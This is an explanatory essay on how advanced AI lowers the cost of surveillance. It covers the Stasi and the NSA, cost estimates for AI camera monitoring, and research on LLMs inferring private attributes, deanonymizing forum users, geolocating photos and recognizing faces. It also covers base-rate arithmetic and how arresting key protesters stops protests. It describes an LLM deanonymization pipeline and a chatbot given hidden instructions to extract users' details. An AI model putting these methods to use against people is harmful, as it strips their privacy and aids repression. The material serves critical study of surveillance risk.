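# Surveillance and monitoring capabilities as a source of risk from advanced AI

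## What surveillance is, and what used to limit it

Surveillance is the systematic observation of people or institutions in order to influence, manage or control them. Governments watch citizens and other governments, employers watch staff, and companies watch customers. Much of the information they need is already recorded. Phone companies log where phones go, banks log payments, and cameras film streets. For a long time, most of these records went unexamined because paying people to examine them was expensive. Advanced AI, meaning software that can read text, follow speech and interpret images on almost any subject, removes much of that expense. The resulting risks range from harm to one person to a regime that its subjects can no longer remove.

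### Surveillance and its neighbours

This definition is close to a standard one in sociology. Lyon (2022), in *Surveillance*, describes surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for the purpose of influence, management, protection or direction. The definition above also covers institutions, since a government may want to know how a court will rule or whom a party will nominate. It doesn't list protection as a separate purpose because protecting a population from disease or crime means managing somebody's conduct.

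Data collection alone falls short of surveillance. A phone company that keeps call logs for billing holds records of people without trying to influence them. The difference is the purpose, which can change quickly while the records remain. Monitoring machines can become surveillance in the same way, as when an employer uses readings from a truck's brake-wear sensor to discipline the driver.

Espionage is harder to separate from surveillance. Lyon holds that spying is always secret and implies enmity or competition, whereas surveillance can be open, as with a police patrol. In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) instead distinguishes them by the information collected. A detective who spies on someone reports what that person said, while one who keeps the person under surveillance reports where they went, whom they met and what they bought. It seems best to reserve "espionage"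 for secret collection against a rival and to let "surveillance" cover both words and movements. Schneier's contrast still matters, because tracking movements became cheap long before understanding conversations did.

Oversight is the power of an outside body to learn what a watching organisation does, judge it and stop it. Taken literally, the definition of surveillance covers oversight too, since a parliamentary committee observes an institution in order to control it. The committee differs in that it has a mandate to examine how officials use powers that the public lent them, and the officials know that it does so. If it read the same officials' private messages to gain leverage over them, it would be conducting surveillance.

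### Mass and targeted surveillance

Targeted surveillance is the observation of someone the watcher has already singled out for a stated reason. Mass surveillance is the observation of all or much of a population without prior suspicion of each person. Most cases are easy to classify, but it is harder to classify a system in which a state stores every phone call in the country and nobody hears any of them until an officer types in a name.

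The scheme combines mass surveillance with targeted searches. Storing everyone's calls in order to search them later is mass surveillance, as critics will say, because the state suspects hardly any of the people it records. Defenders will call the scheme targeted because officers listen only to people they have a reason to ask about, but this describes only the searches. A good reason to search for one person's calls does not justify storing everyone's. Storing a call can count as observation even if nobody hears the recording, since Lyon allows that surveillance can make people visible without any operator's deliberate attention. Callers are visible in that sense if an officer can retrieve their words at will.

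Stored data also lets a search reach into the past. A wiretap that a judge orders today records what the suspect says from now on, whereas a search of stored calls can cover years when nobody suspected him of anything. Schneier adds that stored data permits searches with no name in them, such as a search for every red sedan that used a certain road in the past month. The defender's argument fails for searches by trait, because they check everyone's data.

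US banks must report suspicious-looking transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. In the podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, the software and finance writer McKenzie says that FinCEN receives about 4 million reports a year and that nobody reads 99.99% of them. McKenzie also says that US immigration enforcement agents alone query the database about a million times a year. These are a commentator's estimates, not official counts, but it is clear enough that a report can sit unread for years until somebody searches for the customer's name.

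### From record to consequence

A stored record harms nobody until someone uses it. Six steps lead from an event to its consequence, and before AI some cost far more than others.

| Step | What the watcher does | Cost before AI |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Records an event, such as a call, a payment or a face in the street | Cheap once phones, cards and cameras did it automatically |
| Identify | Attaches a name to the record | Cheap where the record carried an account or phone number, slow for a face or a voice |
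| Link | Joins records of the same person from different sources | Cheap where the sources shared an identifier, otherwise work for a clerk or detective |
| Infer | Derives facts that the person never disclosed | Human work wherever the answer depended on what someone meant |
| Predict | Estimates what the person will do | Cheap for simple scores from tidy data, human work for plans and intentions |
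| Act | Fines, refuses, threatens, persuades or arrests | Mostly human work, apart from a few fixed rules such as speed limits |

*AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney, Schneier on Security, 2026) describes a case that includes nearly every step in the sequence. Lao Duan, a Chinese citizen, lost his job, could not repay a series of loans and ended up on a blacklist. When he visited Beijing, a camera at a major intersection captured his face (collect). The city's system matched the face to a name (identify) and to the blacklist entry (link). It treated the debt as evidence of his character (infer), and a large electronic billboard nearby displayed his face, name and citizen number with a message that he was untrustworthy (act). Prediction played no visible part, which is common enough, since a watcher can skip a step.

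The slowest step in surveillance limits the pace of the rest. Schneier observes that following a person once meant paying someone to walk behind them, and that phones, credit cards and messaging services then made location, purchases and contacts available in bulk. Conversations remained harder to monitor because, although wiretaps and room bugs are old technology, somebody still had to listen to the output and make sense of it. Some censors tried to avoid that labour by filtering for particular words, but the filters were coarse and users could easily bypass them.

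### Practical obscurity

People therefore had a protection that owed little to law, called practical obscurity. Facts about them were recorded, but finding and connecting those facts took too much effort. People relied on this protection without naming it. McKenzie, who once worked in a corporate communications department, recalls that such departments scripted executives closely for television but let them talk freely on podcasts, because they assumed nobody would still be listening at minute forty-eight. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, makes a similar point about London, where cameras are everywhere but nobody watches the footage, even when a bicycle is stolen and its owner wants someone to check.

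East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, is the standard example of how many people surveillance required when people did nearly all of the work. It had about 91,000 full-time staff on 31 October 1989, or one for roughly every 180 inhabitants, according to *Staatssicherheit*, a collection of essays by historians of the ministry (Münkel 2015). The Soviet KGB had one for almost 600 inhabitants. BStU, the German authority that took charge of the Stasi's files, puts the number of unofficial Stasi collaborators at 189,000. Together, the Stasi's staff and collaborators made up about one in sixty East Germans.

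The ratio needs to be read with care because the payroll included passport officers at the border and shop assistants in the housing estate where the Politburo lived. Just under 4,000 of the collaborators were assigned to infiltrate groups that the ministry regarded as hostile, while about 30,000 arrangements involved little more than lending a flat, a telephone or a letterbox for secret contacts. Münkel's contributors warn that the number of informers is a poor guide to how far the ministry reached into society.

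Even so, the labour was enormous. According to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the ministry's documents, Stasi officers in postal uniforms worked in concealed rooms at 15 sorting offices and filtered the country's entire letter traffic. From the 1970s they had machines to open and reseal envelopes, but people still had to read the letters. Listening to every telephone call would have taken even more labour. If each of 16 million inhabitants had spent ten minutes a day on the phone, with two people to a call, there would have been about 1.3 million hours of calls a day. Monitoring them all would have required some 167,000 listeners on eight-hour shifts, nearly twice the ministry's whole staff.

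The ministry still kept growing, from about 16,000 employees in 1956, and grew fastest between 1968 and 1982. By then, according to Münkel, only a fairly small part of the staff dealt with dissidents, critical writers and the churches, while mass surveillance and its bureaucracy took up more and more people. A crisis in the state's finances slowed the expansion after 1983, and no court or parliament played a part.

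The American National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was limited instead by how much data it could analyse. After the attacks of September 2001 it gathered data automatically and on a vast scale, and its director Keith Alexander aimed to "collect it all". Ball, who worked on the *Guardian*'s reporting of the documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden in 2013, writes that the government could not analyse so much data in real time. After spending billions of dollars, he says, the agency could show Congress only one success for the programme, a case involving an $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. In conversation with McKenzie, the journalist Garrison Lovely cites retired intelligence officials who said they could not review even 1% of what they collected. He recalls that analysts relied on keyword searches and transcribed many calls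 by hand. McKenzie adds that translators were scarce.

This evidence is second-hand and supports only limited conclusions. A programme can have few successes because there were few plots to find, in which case more analysts would not have helped. The agency could also have done harm while reading only 1%, depending on which 1% its analysts chose. But the contrast with East Germany holds. The Stasi needed people both to gather information and to understand it. At the NSA, machines did most of the gathering, and the remaining practical obscurity depended on a shortage of people who could read, listen and translate. AI relieves that shortage. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) notes that people can already ask an AI questions about video footage in ordinary language and get answers.

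Practical obscurity always protected people unevenly. It greatly helped those nobody was interested in, but did almost nothing for a dissident to whom the Stasi had assigned officers. It also hid real crimes, presumably including some in those unread bank reports. No legislature enacted this protection, so it can disappear without a repeal. McKenzie expects existing surveillance systems to become much more effective within a few years without another vote or much more money.

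### Who watches whom, and what harm follows

The most obvious watcher is a state, but a faction within a state may also watch the rest of it. In the 1960s, according to Münkel's collection, the Stasi placed its own officers throughout the East German government's inspection unit and so gained control of a central post in the state apparatus. The ruling party forbade the Stasi to spy on party offices without the responsible party leader's consent. Companies watch people to sell them things, and criminals do so to steal or extort. An AI system could become a watcher if someone gave it access to people's messages and the means to report or act on what it found.

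The targets of surveillance are just as varied. They can be individuals, opposition groups, officials, courts, firms or other states. Who they are matters as much as how many there are, because a watcher who learns the secrets of a few judges may do more damage to a country than one who knows the shopping habits of millions of people.

For that reason, it helps to sort harms by scale. A person can be publicly shamed, as Lao Duan was, or lose a job, be refused a loan or be arrested. A political system is harmed when opposition parties, courts, journalists or elections can no longer function, even if those doing the surveillance have acted against only a few people. Schneier on Security describes a slower form of this second harm. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana became accepted over decades because some people lived differently while law and prevailing morals were still against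 them, and close surveillance could have discouraged them from trying.

The most serious harm is irreversible harm to a society, above all lock-in, in which a political order becomes so stable that its subjects can no longer change it. Surveillance in East Germany did damage that outlasted the state, but it did not produce lock-in. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, the economists Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) used regional differences in the density of Stasi spies, including differences across administrative borders, to estimate the effects of spying after German reunification. They found that people's trust in one another and in institutions stayed lower where spies had been denser. The state itself fell while it still had one of the largest secret police forces in the world relative to population.

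One thesis about surveillance by advanced AI is that two pathways to harm matter most at all of these scales. The first is information asymmetry, in which the watcher knows a great deal about the watched, who know little about the watcher and cannot tell how much it knows about them. The second is oversight failure, in which the overseer lacks the knowledge, authority or will to stop an abuse. If the thesis is right, most serious harm should involve at least one of these, and it should shrink when the watched learn more or the overseers grow stronger. Harm that needs neither would count against the thesis. For example, police may arrest the wrong person on a false match that everyone involved believed in good faith, or citizens may fall silent even though they know exactly what the state records and an honest court supervises its use.

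## What AI can do with recorded data

Practical obscurity lasted as long as it was expensive to examine recorded data. Researchers have now measured how much it costs to use AI for several kinds of this work, and how often the AI makes mistakes. The results vary widely by task and depend heavily on how much a person has already made public.

### The price of watching every camera

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) roughly estimates the cost of having AI look through every surveillance camera in the United States. He assumes that there are 100 million cameras and that a model examines one still frame from each every ten seconds. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text or image data. Patel assumes 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of 10 cents per million tokens, which he says is enough for a fairly good open-source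 model.

A year contains about 3.15 million ten-second intervals, so each camera would produce 3.15 billion tokens. Processing them would cost $315 a year, or about 3.6 cents an hour. The total for all 100 million cameras would be $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion. The hourly cost is far below a human guard's wage, although a guard sees continuous movement and the model processes only six still images a minute.

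The total rises and falls in proportion to the number of frames and cameras.

| One frame every | All cameras | 10% of cameras | 1% of cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $315 billion | $31.5 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Ten seconds | $31.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $315 million |
| Minute | $5.3 billion | $526 million | $53 million |

Surveillance rarely requires footage from every camera. One percent of cameras could cover the main railway stations, the government districts and the streets around an opposition party's offices. Checking one frame a minute would miss many people walking past but would show a crowd gathering or a car parked outside a house all night.

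Patel also assumes that a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper every year, which would cut his figure to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. He offers no evidence for that rate. The research group Epoch AI found in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price of matching a fixed test score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test. Tenfold is near the low end of that range, but the tests covered subjects such as science questions and programming, and the price of reading camera frames may change at a different rate. Patel's conclusion could still hold if prices fell much more slowly than he assumes. After four years, $31.5 billion would shrink to about $3 million if prices fell tenfold each year, about $390 million if they fell threefold, and about $2 billion if they halved.

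The costs he leaves out are a bigger problem. He counts only the cost of the model's input. If the model also wrote a 100-token description of each frame, at four times the input price per token, the bill would grow by 40%. A government would also have to buy, compel or steal access to the cameras, many of which belong to shops, landlords and householders, and then move and store the frames. At 100 kilobytes each, a year's frames would fill about 32 billion gigabytes, though an agency could keep only the descriptions.

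The scheme would also require a large supply of computing power, because models would have to read 10 billion tokens per second, day and night. If one chip could read 10,000 tokens per second, the scheme would need a million chips, and a buyer who needed that many might have to pay more than today's price per token.

Working something out from a frame also costs far more than describing it. At Patel's price, describing a frame costs a hundredth of a cent. When Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, had models reason step by step about where a photograph was taken, each image cost 12 to 17 cents, over a thousand times as much. Reasoning about every frame this way would cost tens of trillions of dollars a year. A realistic system would describe every frame cheaply and save the expensive reasoning for a few, so it would overlook whatever the first pass missed.

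### Deriving what people never disclosed

Text takes much less computation to process than video, and people reveal more in it than they intend. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) includes a Reddit-style comment complaining about a nasty intersection where the writer always gets stuck waiting for a hook turn. The comment doesn't name a city, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, identified it as Melbourne because drivers there are known for that manoeuvre.

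Staab and colleagues were the first to test broadly how well language models can infer personal attributes from text. They sampled 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments and spent about 112 hours labelling them for eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. Nine models then guessed the same attributes from the comments alone. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). The researchers estimated that using models costs a hundredth as much as using human labellers and is 240 times as fast.

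The material favoured the models because the comments came from forums where people were likely to mention personal details, and the researchers scored only the 1,066 labels they were at least fairly sure of. Nobody checked those labels with the people who wrote the comments. The experiment therefore shows that a model could nearly match a careful human reader's conclusions at a tiny fraction of the price. It doesn't measure how often either would be right about someone who reveals little.

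Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that removed the place names, organisations, dates and ages it detected. GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55% accuracy, down from about 86%, because local slang and habits remained in the text.

Someone monitoring people can also use a chatbot to prompt them to write things that reveal personal details. In 224 simulated conversations, one copy of GPT-4 played a friendly chatbot with hidden instructions to find out the user's age, sex and home town, while another played a user who was supposed to keep them private. The chatbot guessed correctly 59.2% of the time. Real people might be more or less guarded than the simulated users.

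### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Re-identification finds the name of a writer who might otherwise be known only as a nurse of about 45 in Melbourne. Researchers measure its success by recall, the share of findable people whom a system correctly identifies, and precision, the share of its answers that are right. Having a system answer only when its confidence score is high raises precision but lowers recall.

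In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, from their posts. The users had all linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, had a model remove names, handles and links, and gave the result to an AI agent, a model that can search the web and follow up what it finds. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

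To work on a larger scale they built a system with four steps:

1. A language model extracts revealing facts from each person's posts.
2. A search compares numerical summaries of those facts and draws up a shortlist of similar people.
3. A stronger model reads the shortlist and picks one candidate or none.
4. The system gives an answer only if its confidence passes a chosen threshold.

Lermen and colleagues used an AI system to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, the system correctly matched 45.1% of the profiles. An older statistical method, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous film ratings released by Netflix, matched 0.1%. In a separate run that varied the number of candidate accounts, the AI system's recall was only 33.0% with all 89,000. Its exact recall is therefore uncertain, but both figures are hundreds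 of times higher than the older method's.

The system did much worse when people had revealed little. In a test on Reddit's film forums, where it could use only what 9,781 users had written about films, it found 2.8% of them at 99% precision. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Lermen and colleagues also acknowledge that people who publicly link their accounts are probably easier to identify than people who try to hide.

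Classical methods were already good at matching records in structured tables. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents recovered 79.2% of identities on the sparsest version of the Netflix data, compared with 56.0% for a classical method. That gain is modest compared with the one on Hacker News, which suggests that language models mainly add the ability to use ordinary writing. In the same study, agents also linked records to people in tasks where nobody had asked them to identify anyone.

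AI agents may also be able to identify people who expected anonymity. The AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues' agent appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, though the researchers could not confirm the matches with certainty. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) covered all 1,250 interviews and reported 43 matches that passed its checks, or 3.4% of the interviews.

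Wen and Li then generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit, so they knew who each subject was. The five best model configurations identified 47% to 48% of the subjects. Much of the difference from 3.4% must come from who the subjects were, because everyone in the artificial set had a public web page that the researchers had used to write the interview, while many of the real interviewees presumably had less information online. The attack on the real interviews also used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. Wen and Li warn that their results don't estimate the rate for the whole population. It is now fairly easy to identify a person who has a public professional profile and talks freely about work, but often harder to identify someone without such a profile.

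Someone using AI for surveillance can also use a model's stated confidence to pick out the answers that are more likely to be correct. When Wen and Li kept only the answers that a model had itself labelled as highly confident, precision rose from 18–45% to 89–97% in six configurations.

Protections were weaker than they looked. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, identified 15% to 28% of the artificial interviews without web search, using only what they had learned in training. When Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, 85.3% were still solved by at least one model. Telling the models to respect privacy had a bigger effect, cutting average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its searches, visible to anyone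 who can read the search log.

### Finding where a photograph was taken

Photographs posted online can reveal a home or a meeting place even after the owner has deleted the location data. Shi and colleagues assembled 525 ordinary outdoor pictures from around the world, excluding landmarks and anything that stated the location outright. Google's Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7% of them within one kilometre of the true location and 58.5% within 25 kilometres, compared with 17.0% and 48.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Climate, terrain and building density usually narrowed the search to a region, and small local details identified the street. Both models are inexpensive, so someone who can pay for a more expensive model might get more accurate results.

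How accurately AI models can work out where a picture was taken depends heavily on the kind of picture. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four collections of images. The best model, GPT-4.1, placed 61% of pictures resembling social-media posts within one kilometre of their true location, but about 85% of those pictures contained text, which gives a model extra clues. On street views from around the world, it came within 100 kilometres only 11.6% of the time.

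*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well AI models and ordinary people could tell where a photograph was taken. Luo and colleagues took 500 photographs in California, including selfies and pictures of private homes, and recruited 268 non-experts online. With a single guess, models that reason before answering came within 1,850 feet of the right place 11.6% of the time on average. Luo and colleagues report that the models were this precise about twice as often as the people. California law treats location data this precise as sensitive.

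Skilled investigators could work out where a photograph was taken before language models existed. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes 500 trials that the investigative group Bellingcat ran in June 2025. A ChatGPT model came first, but Google Lens, an ordinary image-search tool, beat most of the other language models. For photographs, then, AI mainly reduces the training and time needed to do this work.

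AI can also help people hide where a picture was taken. Shi and colleagues had a model find the details that revealed a picture's location and replace them with plausible false ones. The share of pictures that Gemini-3-Flash could locate to within one kilometre fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. This method only protects people who alter their pictures before posting them.

### Recognising faces

The operator of a street camera can use face recognition software to try to identify people who walk past. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public test of this technology, which measures how well companies' software can find one face in a gallery of enrolled faces.

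NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) distinguishes two errors that software can make when it searches a gallery of stored faces. In a false negative, it misses someone who is in the gallery. In a false positive, it returns a match for someone who isn't. The software can be used in two ways. In investigation mode, it lists the most similar faces for a person to examine, however weak the resemblance, so it produces candidates even for someone who isn't in the gallery. In identification mode, it reports a match only if the similarity passes a threshold. A police force therefore can't use a low false negative rate in investigation mode to judge how often the software will return false positives.

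Miss rates on good photographs are now very low. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a rate of 0.15% for the Japanese company NEC. For the August 2025 round, the trade publication Biometric Update reported a miss rate just below 0.001% for the American vendor ROC, in investigation mode against 1.6 million faces. One miss in 100,000 searches would be a startling improvement in a year, and the outlet may have mistaken a fraction of 0.001 (0.1%) for a percentage. In August 2026 the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its software had achieved top performance in the latest round, though vendors publicise the categories in which they do well.

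ROC's result came from photographs taken in immigration lanes and at kiosks for registered travellers. People there stand close to the camera and face it because they want to get through. People on a street move, look down at their phones, wear hats and pass overhead cameras at a distance. None of the published rates above measures how often software would miss people in those conditions.

False positives are also a bigger problem on a street, because most passers-by aren't on a watch list. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 people a day, ten of whom are on the list, and the software wrongly matches 0.1% of the rest. Police would receive about 100 false alerts and at most ten true ones, so an officer who treated every alert as a confirmed identification would soon arrest the wrong person.

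### Why rare targets produce false flags

The problem in that example is the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait being searched for. When the trait is rare, even a small error rate among everyone else produces more false positives than there are targets.

Take a country of 300 million people that contains 3,000 real terrorists. A system scans everyone's records, detects 99% of the terrorists and wrongly flags only 0.1% of other people. It flags 2,970 terrorists and about 300,000 innocent people, so its precision is 1%. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate,

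precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Here *b* is one in 100,000. For even half of the flags to be right, *f* would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000.

The usual remedy is a second check. Suppose it keeps 95% of the true cases and only 1% of the false ones. About 2,820 terrorists and 3,000 innocent people remain, and precision rises to 48%. This works only if the two checks err independently. One model may flag a farmer who buys a lot of fertiliser and rents a van, and a second model that uses the same bank records will probably flag him for the same reason. A visit to the farm would be a much more independent test. The table shows what happens as the second check repeats more of the first one's mistakes.

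| Check | Terrorists flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 2,970 | 300,000 | 1% |
| Second check keeps 1% of false flags | 2,820 | 3,000 | 48% |
| Second check keeps 10% of false flags | 2,820 | 30,000 | 9% |
| Second check keeps 50% of false flags | 2,820 | 150,000 | 2% |

Critics of mass surveillance have often used this arithmetic to argue that it cannot work. The argument is strong against anyone who acts on the first flag, but much weaker against a state with enough staff to check each flag before acting. Spending an hour on each of the 303,000 flags would keep about 170 officers busy for a year, while the Stasi had a staff of 91,000. AI could reduce the work further, though the 300,000 innocent people flagged would still have their private lives examined.

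The argument also depends on how many people the state is looking for. Suppose a government uses the same system, with the same error rates, to find a million critics of its leader. It would correctly flag 990,000 of them and wrongly flag 299,000 other people, so 77% of the people it flagged would be critics. Software that is nearly useless for finding terrorists could therefore be quite good at finding political opponents, because there are more of them. A government that wants to frighten people may also tolerate the errors.

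Re-identification has a base rate too, because many anonymous writers have no matching profile in the collection that the watcher searches. Lermen and colleagues account for this with a longer version of the formula:

precision = *π*·TPR / (*π*·TPR + *π*·FMR + (1 − *π*)·FPIR).

Here *π* is the share of writers who have a match. Among those writers, TPR is the share the system identifies correctly, and FMR is the share for whom it names the wrong person. FPIR is the share of writers without a match for whom it names anyone.

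From this they calculate that a version of their system could still find at least 9% of matchable people at 90% precision if only one writer in 10,000 had a match. That result needs caution because it requires an FPIR of about one in a million, and they tested only about 5,000 writers without a match. A single false match among those writers would have put the FPIR at about one in 5,000 and the precision at about 4%. The result therefore seems to rest on the system making no false matches in about 5,000 attempts, which is impressive but cannot show that the true rate is one in a million.

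### What states have deployed

Researchers ran all of these experiments, mostly on material people had put online. A government could start with far better data, including identity photographs, phone locations and bank records. It is harder to establish what governments have done with AI.

Some of the older surveillance methods are clearly in use. China has matched faces from street cameras, including Lao Duan's in Beijing, to a blacklist, and American police use networks of licence-plate cameras. Neither method requires a language model. In March 2026, Patel thought language models were probably not yet used for anything critical.

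Ball describes a hypothetical in which a US government combines these capabilities. Federal agencies buy commercial data to learn who runs protest accounts, AI personas with months of posting history join the organisers' private chat groups, and face recognition alerts police when particular people approach a protest. He argues that all the technology for this exists and is already in widespread use. The experiments support him on several of these capabilities, but using them in sequence is less reliable than using any one alone. If five steps each worked 90% of the time and failed independently, all five would succeed 59% of the time.

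OpenAI, which can see what people ask of its products, has published direct evidence that states want language models for monitoring. Its February 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, described accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool that scanned social media for discussion of protests in the West. The users claimed that the tool sent reports to Chinese security services. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that another user had asked for help with a proposal to compare travel bookings with police records to warn of journeys by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. The first case rests on a seller's claims about a product and the second is a plan, so neither proves that an agency was running such a system.

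*The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, describes Chinese work on language models that can monitor public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Such models would ease the kind of translator shortage that once limited the NSA.

OpenAI's reports probably understate how much AI is used for surveillance, because the company sees only its own users. Patel expects open-source models to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028 at the latest. If a government ran one on its own computers, AI companies would have no record of it.

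## Information asymmetry between watcher and watched

A government that runs a language model on its own computers can work out a great deal about its citizens without their learning what it has found, or even that it has looked. This is a case of information asymmetry, in which one party to a relationship knows relevant facts that the other does not. In the textbook examples from economics, the person under scrutiny has the advantage. Someone who applies for health insurance knows more about their own health than the insurer does, and an employee knows better than the boss how hard they work. Citizens start with a similar advantage over a ruler, because only they know what they think of him. Surveillance takes that advantage away, while citizens still don't know what the ruler plans or has found out about them.

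Information asymmetry becomes dangerous when the two parties want different things and the one who knows more can also arrest, blackmail or dismiss the other. It does no harm by itself. Patients, for example, benefit from having doctors who usually understand their illnesses far better than they do.

### Four forms of asymmetry

Hidden traits are lasting facts about a person that others cannot see, such as loyalty, faith, illness or sexual orientation. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) uses the term "vertical information problem" to mean that a ruler does not know how hostile each citizen is to the regime. Language models uncover hidden traits when they guess a Reddit user's income or birthplace from a few comments.

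Hidden actions are things people do unobserved. China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system, links population databases to ID scanners in stations, hotels and internet cafés. A local official told Xu in 2015 that when a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes complaints to higher authorities) books a ticket to the provincial capital or Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. The police can do this without knowing what the petitioner believes.

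People may also not know who else would act. Someone who would join a protest of a thousand people, but not one of ten, needs to know how many others would come. Xu calls citizens' ignorance of one another's views the horizontal information problem. A state that reads everyone's messages can estimate the turnout, while each citizen knows only what a few friends have said. A legal right to see one's own file would not close this gap, because the missing information is in other people's files.

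Finally, people may not know whether they are being watched, when, or what information is collected. Barez, Friend and colleagues, in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, give the example of India's Central Monitoring System, which lets the government tap communications without going through the phone company. Citizens therefore cannot know when the government has looked at their data.

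One form of information asymmetry can occur without another. A driver who passes a signposted speed camera knows about the camera but cannot hide the car's speed from it. A dissident who uses a tapped phone only to call a dentist reveals no secrets, even without knowing that anyone is listening.

### Privacy, secrecy and a society where everyone can watch

Loss of privacy concerns how much others know about a person, whereas information asymmetry is a difference between what two parties know. Neighbours in a small village may know nearly everything about each other, so they have all lost privacy without any of them gaining an advantage. Conversely, an agency that buys only anonymous counts of phones in each city square learns almost nothing about any individual, but can see a crowd forming before the people in it know how large it is.

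Deliberate secrecy is only one cause of information asymmetry. A government could publish every camera image it collects and still know far more than its citizens if it alone could afford to have AI analyze the images. Practical obscurity would still protect the government's conduct, but no longer that of its citizens.

The scientist and novelist David Brin proposed a remedy for asymmetry in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He expected cameras to spread whatever the law said, and argued that citizens should be able to use them to watch the police and other officials. In the most extreme version of such a society, everyone could see every record about everyone else. People would have hardly any privacy, but in theory there would be no asymmetry, so the definition does distinguish asymmetry from a lack of privacy.

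Some of the harm from surveillance should disappear in Brin's society, where everyone has equal access to it. Officers would be less likely to beat a prisoner if the whole town could see into the cell, and people who wanted to protest could find out how many others agreed with them. But a gay teenager in a hostile town would be worse off, because the neighbours could see everything and would not need an informational advantage to make the teenager's life miserable. Citizens who watched an unlawful arrest live would still be unable to arrest the officer. Equal access also would not produce equal knowledge if the state had a million chips and a citizen had a phone. Brin's society therefore counts against any claim that information asymmetry causes all serious harm from surveillance. Asymmetry matters much more when the watcher is a government that needs to hide its own conduct.

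### Why fear keeps a ruler ignorant

The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's real political views for fear of the consequences. A factory worker who despises the ruling party may still applaud at its meetings, because the person in the next seat might report anyone who doesn't. If all 100 workers applaud and 80 of them are pretending, each of the 80 may believe that hardly anyone else shares their opinion. Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including participants.

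The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn from what they say about how much support he has, because frightened people applaud him and give the answers they think he wants. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma.

In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, the political scientist Farrell (2023) writes that an authoritarian ruler wants to stop opponents from organising, which requires silencing them, but also wants to know how angry people are, which requires letting them talk. If he silences them too well, a minor incident may set off protests that he had no reason to expect, as happened in Tunisia before the Arab Spring. Farrell thinks this explains why some authoritarian governments run opinion polls and share the results only with officials, so that the government learns what the public thinks but the public does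 not.

A ruler may not know who his determined opponents are, or how unhappy everyone else is. Solving one of these problems may not solve the other, and surveillance that identifies individuals deals mainly with the first.

### What one well-chosen arrest can do

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model that shows how useful it can be to know who the determined opponents are. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person will join. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are protesting.

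If the police arrest the person with threshold 40 beforehand, the protest grows to 40 people, those with thresholds 0 to 39, and stops because the next person needs 41. In general, removing the person with threshold *k* leaves *k* protesters. If the police choose at random, every turnout from 0 to 99 is equally likely and the average is 49.5. If they arrest the person with threshold 0, nobody protests.

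If several people are arrested at random, the protest stops growing when turnout reaches the lowest threshold among them. For *m* arrests, the average turnout is 101/(*m* + 1) − 1.

| Arrests before the protest | Average number of protesters |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| One person at random | 49.5 |
| Ten people at random | 8.2 |
| One of the ten most willing people, chosen at random | 4.5 |
| The person with threshold 0 | 0 |

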